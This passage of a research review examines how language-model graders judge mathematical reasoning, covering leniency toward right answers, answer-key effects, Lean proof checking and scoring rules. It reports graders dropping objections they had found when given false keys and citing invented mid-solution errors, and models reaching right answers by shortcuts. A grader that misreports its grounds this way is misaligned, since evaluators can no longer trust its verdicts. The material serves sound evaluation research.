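| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |
| 195 lay participants, easier problems only | 74.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the solutions with wrong answers, so the graders might have recognised its style. To rule this out, Sun and colleagues had it write 240 more in the style of the original solutions. Five models still caught between 88.8% and 99.6% of them.

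The lay participants were US adults with at least a high-school education, and they saw only grade-school problems from GSM8K. They solved 80.8% of these and were almost as good at catching flaws. But they also marked down 16.9% of the sound solutions, while no model marked down more than 9.5%. This matters because a grader who marked down everything would catch every flaw. Averaging the share of flaws caught and the share of sound solutions passed gives about 79% for the participants, 71% to 74% for GPT-5 and 87% to 90% for Fable 5. The participants' lead over GPT-5 is therefore smaller than the table suggests, and they had easier problems.

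### Whether a deleted step is always a flaw

The models did worst on deleted steps, and the lay participants did little better than chance on them. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40 and then gives the answer, 25, without the step 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the gap but gave full marks because it assumed the student had done the subtraction "internally".

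That grade is defensible, since most readers could fill the gap in seconds. Yeadon and colleagues would not count the omission as an error. *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, a 2026 study of proof quality, would probably pass the solution too. Its grading prompt deducts one point out of seven for skipping a step that takes little reasoning, and passes any proof that scores at least five. It fails a proof that calls a non-obvious step trivial. A primary-school teacher might still take marks off Henry's solution, because the problem tests two subtractions and the solution shows only one.

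The graders' instructions were also somewhat unclear about how to grade solutions with deleted steps. The six worked examples include a shuffled solution and one with an invented premise, but none with a deleted step. The rubric mentions "logical leaps" only in its description of a grade of 1.

A few of the circular solutions are debatable as well. One is for a problem about a collection of 60 vehicles with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cites a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and states that there must be 20 trucks, because 20 and its double add up to 60. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, and Sun and colleagues treat that grade as a rationalisation. The solution doesn't derive the 20, but it does include a valid check that only one number can pass.

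Disputes over deleted steps can't account for all of GPT-5's failures. It gave full marks to about 484 of the 1,001 flawed solutions. Even if those included all 228 solutions with a deleted step, GPT-5 still passed at least 256 of the other 773, or about a third. Fable 5 passed only about 166, so in principle all of its misses could be solutions with a deleted step.

Clearer instructions might not help much either. In a further test, three open models received a short prompt with instructions to fail any solution with a logical gap, even if the answer was right. They caught at least 88% of the circular arguments, but only 17% to 50% of the shuffled solutions and 14% to 41% of those with a deleted step.

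### Swapping the answer inside the model

In their written reasoning, many graders solved the problem first, confirmed that the answer matched, and then praised or excused the faulty steps, which may explain why they missed flaws. This evidence is rough, because another language model classified the reasoning and agreed with human labels only about 74% of the time. Written reasoning may also leave out what determined the verdict.

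Sun and colleagues therefore tested the answer's influence directly, on four open models. They took flawed solutions that a model had passed and added 1 to the final answer. In one version of the test, the model read the altered text. In another, the researchers ran the model on the altered text and saved the numbers that its layers computed at the position of the answer. They then inserted those numbers in place of the original ones while the model read the original text, so that it processed a right answer as if it were wrong.

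The table shows how often a "correct" verdict changed to "incorrect".

| Model | Answer changed in the text | Representation swapped in all layers | Swapped in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The answer influences the verdict, but that alone doesn't prove that a right answer hides flaws. A grader that had overlooked the flaw should also change its verdict when the answer becomes wrong. In one case, GPT-oss-20B passed an empty argument for simplifying an algebraic expression. When the right answer was replaced with a wrong one, it failed the solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, but still didn't object to the argument. Better evidence would be a grader that finds a specific error and then drops the objection because the answer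 looks right.

Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the models' internal activity whether the reasoning was sound. It recognised 84% to 93% of the shuffled solutions as flawed, while the models' verdicts caught at most half, which hints that the models detected flaws that their verdicts did not reflect. For solutions with a missing premise, the classifier did little better than the verdicts, so the models seem not to have detected those flaws at all.

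None of these graders was given an answer key. Withholding the key therefore doesn't remove the influence of a correct answer if the grader can work out the answer itself.

### Graders with and without the answer key

Planted flaws may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own. Yeadon and colleagues used natural mistakes in 237 solutions to hard physics questions. Eight language models, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, looked for the first false step in each solution, once without the answer key and once with a reference answer that the prompt described as known to be correct. That prompt also included a warning that a right answer can follow a false step.

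| Solutions | Flagged without the key | Flagged with the key |
|---|---|---|
| 83 with a wrong answer | about 65% | about 95% |
| 24 with a right answer and an error | about 52% | about 44% |
| 130 with a right answer and no error | 34% | 24% |

Giving graders the answer key raised error detection by 29.9 percentage points on solutions with wrong answers. On solutions that contained an error but reached the right answer, detection changed by −8.3 points (95% interval −19.6 to +3.0), so there was no measurable gain. A grader with the key can tell from a wrong answer alone that the solution contains an error, but the key gives no such clue when the answer is right.

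The middle row has only 24 solutions, so a modest benefit or a larger loss is still possible. Most of the errors in those solutions were also incidental, so missing them matters little. The graders caught the two decisive errors 88% of the time without the key and 56% with it, but two solutions are too few to support a conclusion.

Graders were unreliable on right answers even without the answer key. On average, they flagged about 12 of the 24 flawed solutions and 45 of the 130 sound ones, so only about one flag in five was correct. Fable 5 did much better than average. It passed 96% of the solutions without errors and flagged 73% of those with errors, a group that includes solutions with wrong answers.

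Yeadon and colleagues summarise performance with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed. Random guessing and flagging every solution both score 0.5. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 94.5% of all solutions and scored 0.525. The eight graders' average rose from 0.637 without the key to 0.796 with it, which looks like a large improvement in judging reasoning.

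A program that ignores the reasoning and flags a solution exactly when its final answer differs from the key would do better. It would catch the 83 flawed solutions with wrong answers, miss all 24 with right answers, and pass all 130 sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of (83/107 + 130/130)/2 = 0.888. When the researchers counted only solutions with right answers, giving the graders the key barely changed their average, from 0.586 to 0.597.

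### False keys

To separate the effect of the key from the effect of the reasoning, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the graders false keys for unchanged solutions. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, the false key was the solution's own answer. Flagging was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true key and 38.9 points lower than with no key.

In 177 cases, a grader without the answer key correctly identified the first error. Graders given the true key passed only 2 of these solutions, while graders given the false key passed 98 (55%). Unlike the swapped representations, this result is evidence that a false key can lead graders to drop an objection they were able to find in the same text.

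Conversely, when the researchers presented another model's wrong answer as the key for 50 sound solutions, flagging rose by 58.0 points. In 83% of the new flags, the grader cited a step in the middle of the solution instead of the conflict with the key, so someone reading those verdicts would think it had found a specific mistake.

False answer keys also misled stronger graders. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the solutions with wrong answers when it had no key, but 19% when it had a false key that matched the wrong answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84% to 27%.

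The prompt described the key as correct, so it was reasonable for the graders to give it weight. But a grader that does so is no longer an independent check on the reasoning. Keys can also be wrong when no experimenter has deliberately supplied a false one. Of the 99 keys that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed, 16 were defective. A model that reached the same wrong answer as such a key would benefit from the match.

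### Trained scorers and prompted graders

Some automated graders are models trained specifically to score solutions, often one step at a time. Sun and colleagues tested three step scorers and one model that scores whole solutions. The four models detected 41.6% to 67.8% of the planted flaws, and only 18% to 49% of the deleted steps.

The way researchers train step scorers may be part of the cause. To avoid paying people for labels, a developer can have a language model continue a solution many times from a given step, then label the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. A strong model often fixes a gap or slip as it continues, so the faulty step gets a good label. Sun and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it.

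Mang and colleagues compared how well three small graders found correct answers with flawed reasoning. They used the F1 score, which is twice the number of flawed solutions caught, divided by the sum of the number of solutions flagged and the number actually flawed. A perfect grader scores 1.

| Grader | F1 for finding flawed solutions |
|---|---|
| Scorer trained to apply a rubric for each problem | 0.693 |
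| Qwen3-4B with a prompt listing the six types of flaw | 0.549 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, a trained step scorer | 0.381 |

The comparison slightly favours the two trained scorers because the researchers chose the pass mark that gave each its best result. It also doesn't separate the value of the rubrics from the value of training on Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores.

Mang and colleagues then used Gemini itself as a grader and reported an F1 of 0.90, which measures how well it recognised sound solutions. By their counts, people judged 304 of 859 solutions to be flawed, and Gemini caught 295 of these but also flagged 93 that people had passed. Its F1 for flawed solutions is lower, at 2 × 295/(388 + 304), or 0.85, and about a quarter of its 388 flags were false alarms.

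F1 scores also depend on how common flaws are. With 304 flawed solutions out of 859, a grader that flagged every solution would score 0.52. If the three small graders were tested on a similar mix, the prompted Qwen3-4B did barely better than this baseline, and the step scorer did worse.

Gemini missed only 3% of the flawed solutions even though its prompt included the answer key, so a key doesn't always make a grader lenient. The prompt described the six types of flaw in detail and asked why a wrong method had still led to the right answer. The solutions also came from small models, whose mistakes may have been easier to spot than those of the leading models in the physics study.

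Graders can be lenient even when there is no final answer to check. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compares people and language models as graders of university-level proofs, many of which have no short answer. The models tended not to give zero to anything mathematically coherent, even if it was irrelevant to the problem. This tendency may also explain some of the leniency in other studies.

### Whether a panel's rates are lower bounds

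Ren and colleagues used a key-blind panel of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to detect shortcuts. The panel flagged a solution if at least two models did. No model judged its own solutions, so both of the others had to flag those. The panel agreed with experts on 75.4% of the solutions the experts had labelled. It found 63 of 103 shortcuts (61%) and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 sound solutions (17%).

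Because the 40 misses outnumber the 32 false alarms, Ren and colleagues describe all their published rates as lower bounds. But the balance between misses and false alarms depends on how common shortcuts are. If the true share of solutions with shortcuts is r, the panel should flag a share of

0.61r + 0.17(1 − r)

This equals r when r is about 30%. Above that, the panel flags too few solutions, and below it, too many.

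| True share with shortcuts | Share the panel would flag |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 35% |
| 60% | 43% |

In the labelled sample, 35% of solutions had shortcuts, so the formula predicts undercounting there. Many of the published rates are below 30%, where the same error rates would lead to overcounting. For example, the panel flagged 20.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's solutions, which would correspond to a true rate of about 9%.

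However, the formula can't be right for every group of solutions, because it never gives a share below 17%. The panel flagged 14.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions, 12.3% of Kimi K3's and 2.2% of the solutions to textbook problems. The first two figures could fit the formula, since the 17% comes from only 190 solutions and the true false-alarm rate might be as low as 12%. The 2.2% is too low to fit, because even if every flag on a textbook problem was a false alarm, the false-alarm rate there was only about 2%.

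The error rates also differ by subject. The false-alarm rates below follow from the shares that Ren and colleagues report for experts and panel.

| Subject | Shortcuts found | False alarms | True share at which the panel's count is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 76% | 17% | 41% |
| Physics | 58% | 10% | 19% |
| Chemistry | 44% | 25% | 30% |

So the panel's error rates must change with the model, the subject or the difficulty of the problem, and the figures from the labelled sample don't show whether a particular published rate is too low or too high.

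The choice of sample offers some support for the lower-bound claim. Ren and colleagues deliberately included many solutions that an earlier automated grader had flagged. The sample therefore had too many sound solutions that look suspicious, which inflates the false-alarm rate, and too few shortcuts that look sound, which inflates the share of shortcuts found. In the full set of solutions, the panel's false-alarm rate was probably below 17%, and the share of shortcuts it found was probably below 61%. The corrected estimates for the three leading models were higher in every subject, which also supports the claim.

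The case for a lower bound is therefore reasonable for those three models on hard problems. It is weaker for the other eight, because all the labelled solutions came from the three panel members. Solutions from the other eight had three graders instead of two, and two votes were still enough to flag them, so both correct flags and false alarms were more likely. Labelling a random sample from each model at each level of difficulty would show whether the lower bound holds.

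### Designing a fair test of a grader

A test of how well a grader judges reasoning should include grading without the answer key. The researchers can reveal the key afterwards and ask for a second verdict, as long as they keep both verdicts. When Yeadon and colleagues did this, of the flawed solutions the graders had first passed, they flagged 93.8% of those with a wrong final answer but only 18.0% of those with a correct one. The graders also withdrew some correct flags.

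A report should list a grader's results on solutions with right answers separately, including both the share of flaws it catches and its false alarms on sound solutions. Otherwise, an overall score can hide the fact that the grader only compares final answers. Changing the answer key for a few solutions is an easy further check, because a large change in the grader's verdicts shows that it relies heavily on the key.

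Graders should also have to say where the error is. Without the key, the eight graders in the physics study flagged 62% of the flawed solutions but named the exact first false step in only 26%. With the key, they flagged 84% and named the exact step in 38%, and more of the flags fell after the true first error. Ambiguity between neighbouring steps explains only part of the difficulty in locating errors. On 19 solutions where the people and the models that made the labels had chosen the same step, graders without the key found it only 38% of the time.

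Hiding later steps from the grader is a less promising remedy. Graders had a balanced accuracy of 0.614 when given one step at a time without the steps that followed, compared with 0.637 when given the whole solution. A false alarm on any one step flagged the whole solution, so long solutions were at greater risk of being wrongly flagged.

A full reference solution can be more useful than a bare answer because it gives the grader reasoning to compare with the chatbot's. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested graders on 1,000 olympiad proofs, each paired with a reference solution and an expert's mark. Cheap models were as accurate as leading ones at deciding whether a proof passed. In an earlier study without reference solutions, cheap models were about 10% less accurate.

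### Formal proof checking

In mathematics, a program can check a proof without relying on a language model to judge it. Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so a plausible final answer can't influence it. But models usually write their reasoning in ordinary language, which has to be translated into Lean first.

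A translation of a reasoning step into Lean must preserve any mistake in the step. When a model divides x² = 2x by x and overlooks the solution x = 0, a faithful translation states that every number x with x² = 2x is equal to 2. This is false, so Lean will not accept any proof of it. If the translator adds the condition that x is not 0, the statement becomes true and no longer shows the model's mistake. *FaithformBench* (2026), which tests the translation of single reasoning steps into Lean, therefore requires faithful translations of both valid and invalid steps.

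Lean can check that a translated statement is well formed, but not that it has the intended meaning. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) accepted a translation only if Lean could process it and two language models agreed that its meaning was right. This test matched the majority of human judges in 91.5% of cases. When an AI agent could revise its translations using Lean's error messages, Lean accepted more of them, but nearly half of the additional translations failed the test of meaning.

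Formal checking therefore still depends partly on language models as graders. *FaithSieve* (2026) prompts a model to check whether each Lean statement matches the written step, including its objects and the direction of its implication. In *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), a model translates the Lean statement back into English without seeing the code comments. Separate checks test the statement numerically and look for statements that are true only because their assumptions can never hold.

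Lean may also verify a different argument from the one the model wrote. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), a model had to write a complete Lean proof after its ordinary reasoning. On two sets of logic problems, only 13.8% and 4.4% of attempts passed. The proofs that passed were usually a single command that made Lean find the proof automatically, and they bore little resemblance to the written steps. Such a proof confirms the conclusion without checking the written reasoning.

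To grade the reasoning, a checker has to test each written step using only what came before it. Someone must still decide how much missing work Lean may fill in. In Henry's problem, Lean could supply 40 − 15 = 25 at once, so a successful check would not show whether the student should have written that step.

Checking each step separately can also miss that a proof is incomplete. In user studies of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks people's written proofs with Lean, experts reviewed 137 proofs. They found at least one wrong step in 57, and another 24 were incomplete even though every step was correct. A checker therefore has to confirm both that each step is valid and that the steps reach the required conclusion.

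Outside mathematics, many errors are in the premises, such as MedGemma's claim that pulmonary fibrosis does not usually cause clubbed fingertips. Lean could check whether a conclusion follows from that claim, but a grader would need medical knowledge to see that the claim is false.

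## Combining the two judgements into one score

After a grader has judged the final answer and the reasoning, someone has to decide how many marks each combination of verdicts earns. That decision can change which of two models ranks higher, even when everyone agrees on the verdicts.

### Five scoring rules

Let s be the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly with sound reasoning, f the percentage it answers correctly with flawed reasoning, and w the percentage it answers wrongly despite sound reasoning. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A gets 80 right, 20 of them with flawed reasoning, so s = 60 and f = 20. Model B gets 72 right, 4 of them with flawed reasoning, so s = 68 and f = 4. Neither gives sound reasoning for a wrong answer, so w = 0 for both.

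| Rule | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only scoring | s + f | 80 | 72 |
| Strict scoring (answer and reasoning must both be good) | s | 60 | 68 |
| Partial credit c for a right answer with flawed reasoning | s + cf | 70 if c = 0.5 | 70 if c = 0.5 |
| The same, plus credit d for sound reasoning with a wrong answer | s + cf + dw | 70 if c = 0.5 | 70 if c = 0.5 |
| Two separate scores | s + f and s + w | 80 and 60 | 72 and 68 |

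Model A leads by 8 points when only answers are scored, and model B leads by 8 under strict scoring. A has 8 fewer sound solutions (s) than B but 16 more right answers with flawed reasoning (f), so they tie when each flawed solution earns half credit (c = 0.5). In general, two models tie when c equals the difference in s divided by the difference in f. If they have the same f, changing c can't change their order.

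Some benchmarks already use these rules. *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad questions that each involve several images, includes a strict score alongside ordinary answer matching. Under its grading prompt, a right answer fails if the reasoning has clear logical errors or doesn't justify the result.

*NTIRE 2026 The 3rd Restore Any Image Model (RAIM) Challenge* (2026), a competition in judging image quality, used partial credit in one phase. The organisers multiplied accuracy by 0.7 + 0.3 × a reasoning score, so a model with a reasoning score of zero would still receive 70% of its accuracy. If the reasoning score were the fraction of right answers that had sound reasoning, the product would equal s + 0.7f. A would then score 74 and B would score 70.8.

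There is no natural value for c, the credit given to a right answer with flawed reasoning, but the purpose of the score can suggest one. If the purpose is to predict success on new questions, a scorer could base c on how often the faulty method would work elsewhere. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 correctly gives 1/4, but this method works on only 4 of the 360 fractions of that form, which suggests a c of about 0.01. A correct division accompanied by a false remark about primes should get a c close to 1. It therefore makes more sense to set c separately for errors that the answer depends on and for incidental errors than to use one value for every flaw.

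If the grader can also answer "cannot tell", the scorer can calculate the total twice, counting the doubtful solutions first as sound and then as flawed. The difference between the totals shows how much those solutions affect the score.

### Credit for incomplete or unsuccessful work

*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) combines the two judgements by weighting reasoning at 0.7 and the answer at 0.3. If a grader rates reasoning only as sound or flawed, this is the fourth rule with c = 0.3 and d = 0.7. A wrong answer with sound reasoning then scores more than twice as much as a right answer with flawed reasoning.

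Suppose that 10 of A's 20 wrong answers and 3 of B's 28 wrong answers had sound reasoning. A would score 60 + 6 + 7 = 73, and B would score 68 + 1.2 + 2.1 = 71.3. In mathematics, wrong answers with sound reasoning are too rare to put A ahead in this way, but credit for them could matter in legal forecasting.

The reasoning part of this score starts with the share of steps that a language model accepts, then deducts marks for an early first error and for using more or fewer steps than the reference. The length deduction is 1.5 times as large for too few steps as for too many, so even a valid argument loses marks if it is unusually direct. The paper uses the combined score only for reporting and bases most of its analysis on the reasoning score alone.

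Another approach is to give marks for progress. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the marking scheme attaches a running total to points in the reference solution, and a student earns the highest total reached before making a mistake. An answer that is correct by luck after an early mistake therefore earns no more than a wrong one. This works well if everyone takes the same route, but a correct engineering derivation in *EngTrace* (2025) scores only 1/3 for coverage because it validly bypasses two of the reference's milestones.

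Benchmark designers can sometimes avoid judging prose by asking for intermediate results. *PhysMent* (2026), a test of physics problems, gives partial credit for each correct part of a multi-part answer. Under pass/fail marking, GPT-5.5 scored 50.0% and GLM-5 scored 45.2%. With partial credit, they scored 58.3% and 35.1%. GPT-5.5's lead grew from 4.8 to 23.2 points because GLM-5 more often found the final value but missed intermediate ones. A program can check these values, but it can't check whether the model reached them by sound reasoning.

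### Strict scoring with an unreliable grader

The strict scores of 60 and 68 assume a perfect grader. Suppose instead that the grader misses 39% of flawed solutions and raises a false alarm on 17% of sound ones, the error rates of Ren and colleagues' panel against expert labels. It then passes 83% of sound solutions and 39% of flawed ones:

- Model A: 0.83 × 60 + 0.39 × 20 = 57.6
- Model B: 0.83 × 68 + 0.39 × 4 = 58.0

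B's lead shrinks from 8 points to 0.4. B loses more marks to false alarms because it has more sound solutions, and A gains more from misses because it has more flawed ones.

Both lines have the form 0.83s + 0.39f, which equals 0.83 × (s + 0.47f). On average, strict scoring with this grader ranks models in the same order as partial credit with c = 0.47. The researcher may intend to give flawed reasoning no credit, but because the grader misses some flaws, flawed reasoning earns almost half as much credit as sound reasoning. A and B tie at c = 0.5, so their strict scores are nearly equal.

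The 0.4 is also only an average. If the grader's mistakes are independent, A would score higher than B in roughly 43% of gradings of the same 152 right answers (80 from A and 72 from B).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect screening tests. Applied to strict scoring, it is

s = (P − mR) / (1 − m − a)

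where P is the percentage of questions with a right answer that the grader passes, R is the percentage with a right answer, m is the miss rate and a is the false-alarm rate. For A this gives (57.6 − 0.39 × 80) / 0.44 = 60, and for B it gives 68, so the correction restores the true scores.

Dividing by 0.44 more than doubles the effect of chance in the grader's verdicts, and estimating m and a from human labels adds more random error. Lee and colleagues calculate that for a somewhat better grader, with error rates of 30% and 10%, it can take about 200 labelled examples to get a 95% interval narrower than 10 points, even with an unlimited number of test questions.

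The correction can also mislead if the grader's error rates differ between models. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 25% of B's sound solutions but still only 17% of A's. B's raw score then falls to 52.6. Correcting that score with the 17% rate gives 55.6, which puts B more than 4 points behind A when B is really 8 points ahead.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which correcting for grader error made a comparison less accurate. Language models judged whether answers to biology questions were correct. Google's Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but one grader's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model avoided this false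 certainty, but the interval was then too wide to show which model was better, running from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead.

The grader in that case was close to useless on Gemma's answers. Fiedler measures a grader's quality as 1 minus the sum of its two error rates, so 0 means the verdicts carry no information and 1 means they are perfect. The grader scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Ren and colleagues' panel scores 0.44 on its labelled sample. Fiedler advises researchers to publish this figure for each model, and to weaken their claims if it is low or differs much between models.

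Strict scoring is even harsher when a solution has to pass several graders. If four graders each wrongly fail 5% of sound solutions, and their errors are independent, together they fail 18.5% of sound solutions.

### Rankings under strict scoring

Ren and colleagues' main measure, derivation-adjusted accuracy, is a strict score that gives credit only when the final answer is right and the solution takes no shortcut at the step the question tests. Other flaws in the reasoning don't affect it. The score is the average of C(1 − H) over all questions, where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and H is 1 for a solution with such a shortcut and 0 otherwise. The table shows the six models with the most right answers on competition and HLE problems, with an added column for partial credit.

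| Model | Right answers (%) | Partial credit, c = 0.5 | Derivation-adjusted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 43.1 | 38.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9 | 44.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.7 | 40.3 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6 | 41.6 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 42.2 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 37.6 | 33.1 |

GPT-5.5 falls from first place to third, behind Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With c = 0.5 it is second, and it regains first place only if c is above about 0.76. The other five models in the study, which all had fewer right answers than these six, stay in the same order.

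The new order at the top is uncertain. Each model attempted about 320 problems, so gaps of two to four points could easily be due to chance. Gemini also had an advantage over GPT-5.5 because it was on the grading panel, so only two graders judged its answers instead of three. The same three graders judged Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5, which makes comparing those two fairer, although Kimi returned no response on 7.2% of problems.

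Correcting these scores for the panel's errors doesn't help. With the error rates from the labelled sample, the formula gives Kimi K3 an adjusted accuracy of about 53%, which is impossible because only 46.9% of its answers were right. The panel must have raised false alarms less often on Kimi's right answers than on the labelled sample.

Sheng and colleagues found a larger reversal among models from 2025 in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*. They counted a solution as correct overall only if it passed a check of its answer and four checks of its reasoning. Grok 3 mini had the most right answers, at 71.5%, but only 6.0% of its solutions passed all five checks. OpenAI's o3 had 37.0% right answers but came first overall, with 21.0% of its solutions passing all five. Grok 3 mini would still beat o3 under partial credit with any c above about 0.3.

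### Instructions that forbid shortcuts

A researcher could also try to prevent flawed reasoning, so that fewer marks depend on the grader. Ren and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on competition and HLE problems. They compared a neutral prompt with four sets of instructions that each let the model reply that it could not solve the problem rigorously. The table gives percentages of 1,008 solutions.

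| Instructions | Right answers | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Solutions with a shortcut | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 41.5 | 34.7 | 22.3 | 0.0 |
| List of forbidden shortcuts | 38.3 | 34.8 | 10.5 | 13.2 |
| Prove that the answer is the only possible one | 37.6 | 34.1 | 9.6 | 16.5 |
| Explain the grading rule, and allow a search if it is the intended method | 39.8 | 35.1 | 12.6 | 13.1 |
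| Name a method first, then mark each key step as derived or guessed | 33.3 | 31.3 | 6.9 | 22.5 |

With the strictest instructions, in the last row, reported accuracy fell by 8.2 points, from 41.5% to 33.3%. A drop in right answers that used shortcuts accounts for 4.8 of those points. The other 3.4 are a net loss of solutions that the panel considered sound, which lowered adjusted accuracy from 34.7% to 31.3%. Abstentions rose to 22.5%. The other instructions removed fewer shortcuts but left adjusted accuracy almost unchanged.

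Forbidding shortcuts did not, on the whole, raise adjusted accuracy. Ren and colleagues argue that it should have if the models could derive the answers they had reached by shortcuts, so they conclude that much of the lost score did not reflect real ability. However, the instructions forbidding shortcuts may have made the models cautious enough to abstain from problems they could have solved, or shown them how to make a shortcut look like a derivation. The researchers also wrote the instructions and the grading prompt from the same expert labels, so a drop in flagged solutions doesn't prove an equal drop in shortcuts.

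The harm from strict instructions is clearest in physics. With the neutral prompt, 28.1% of answers were right and adjusted accuracy was 26.7%, so shortcuts had earned few marks. All four versions of the instructions lowered adjusted accuracy, and the strictest cut it to 20.9%. On competition problems, some versions raised it instead. In mathematics, it rose from 51.9% to 56.2% when the model had to prove that its answer was the only one. In chemistry, it rose from 52.4% to 64.3% when the prompt explained the grading rule, although that result comes from only 42 solutions.

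Instructions can also change the ranking. Under the neutral prompt, Gemini had an adjusted accuracy of 43.2% and Claude 41.2%. Under the strictest instructions, Gemini barely changed, at 42.6%, but Claude fell to 33.0% and abstained on 23.5% of problems. A benchmark that uses such instructions therefore also measures how readily a model abstains, and should publish the abstention rate.

### Matching the rule to the purpose

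Strict scoring suits a test of whether readers can rely on a model's explanations, because a right answer doesn't make up for a decisive error in the argument. It also suits questions that ask for an argument. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on theoretical physics research, doesn't accept a correct formula alone when the question asks for its derivation, but it does accept a valid derivation that takes a different route.

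The best objection to strict scoring is that it needs a better grader than most studies have. With the panel's error rates, A and B get almost the same score even though B has 8 more sound solutions. A researcher with a weak grader should have people check a sample of each model's right answers, or make weaker claims. Strict scoring is also unfair on questions that test recall, where the model has nothing to derive. Ren and colleagues recommend derivation-adjusted accuracy only for benchmarks that test derivations, and suggest deciding separately for each subject in a mixed benchmark such as HLE.

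Partial credit is more useful for estimating ability from a short test. A right answer with flawed reasoning is usually some evidence of ability, and scoring it zero discards that evidence. On a long and varied test, scoring only the answers may be enough, without grading the reasoning. However, the amount of partial credit, c, is partly arbitrary, and a developer who picks it after seeing the results can choose which model wins. Fixing c in advance prevents this, and publishing the value at which the leading models tie shows how much the ranking depends on c.

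A partial-credit total can also hide large differences in reasoning. A and B both score 70 with c = 0.5, but a quarter of A's right answers have flawed reasoning, compared with about one in 18 of B's. The choice of scoring method matters less in some school tests. *Examining How Using Dichotomous and Partial Credit Scoring Models Influence Sixth-Grade Mathematical* compared pass/fail marking with partial credit on a problem-solving test and found that the two gave similar results. It recommends choosing a method based on the purpose of the test, the use of the results and the time available.

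Separate scores are the safest choice for a published benchmark with many kinds of reader. A school can give more weight to the explanations, while a company that will only use the answers can ignore the reasoning score. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026) has a grader rate from 1 to 100 how well the reasoning supports the option the model chose, without seeing the answer key or judging whether the option is right.

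Scoring reasoning separately can also distinguish models that are equally accurate. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate the reasoning of nine small open models on six benchmarks. They used only the 10% of each model's outputs in which the model was most confident. Two models each answered 63.6% of a set of MATH problems correctly, but their reasoning scores differed by 16.5 points out of 100. Across all the benchmarks, the most accurate model ranked seventh on reasoning, while the eighth most accurate ranked second.

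That second-placed model answered only 42.9% of questions correctly, so few people would choose it on its reasoning score alone. The score also mixes reasoning quality with the model's confidence, since a model scores poorly if it is most confident in its worst arguments.

The main objection to separate scores is that people who have to pick one model will combine them anyway, often without saying how. They may not be able to do this properly from the two totals alone. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly and reasons soundly on 70%, the share where it does both could be anything from 50% to 70%. A benchmark should therefore publish s, f and w for each model so that readers can apply any of the five rules.

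Training is different because reinforcement learning ultimately needs a single reward for each output. A developer who grades both the answer and the reasoning must choose values for c and d, even if they would rather keep the two scores separate.

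## What happens when the score is used to select or train models

Many developers avoid choosing c and d by rewarding only the final answer, which sets c to 1 and d to 0. In an ordinary test, a lucky guess then earns one undeserved mark. The effect can be much larger when a model gets many attempts at each problem, or when developers train on its successful attempts.

### Many attempts at one problem

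Pass@N counts a problem as solved if at least one of N attempts has the right answer. If each attempt has a chance g of reaching that answer by luck, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − g)^N. With g = 1%, this is 10% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. On AIME, a program that picked whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would get credit for solving 64% of the problems in 1,024 attempts.

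Verified pass@N counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both the right answer and sound reasoning. It can rank models differently from ordinary pass@N, which checks only the answer. Suppose that on a set of hard problems, model C reaches the right answer by sound reasoning in 1% of attempts and never by luck, while model D does so soundly in 0.1% of attempts and by luck in 2%. Model D would score higher on pass@N but lower on verified pass@N.

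| | Pass@1 | Pass@100 | Verified pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 1% | 63% | 63% |
| Model D | 2.1% | 88% | 10% |

A developer who selects a model by pass@100 would choose D, although C is far more likely to produce a sound solution.

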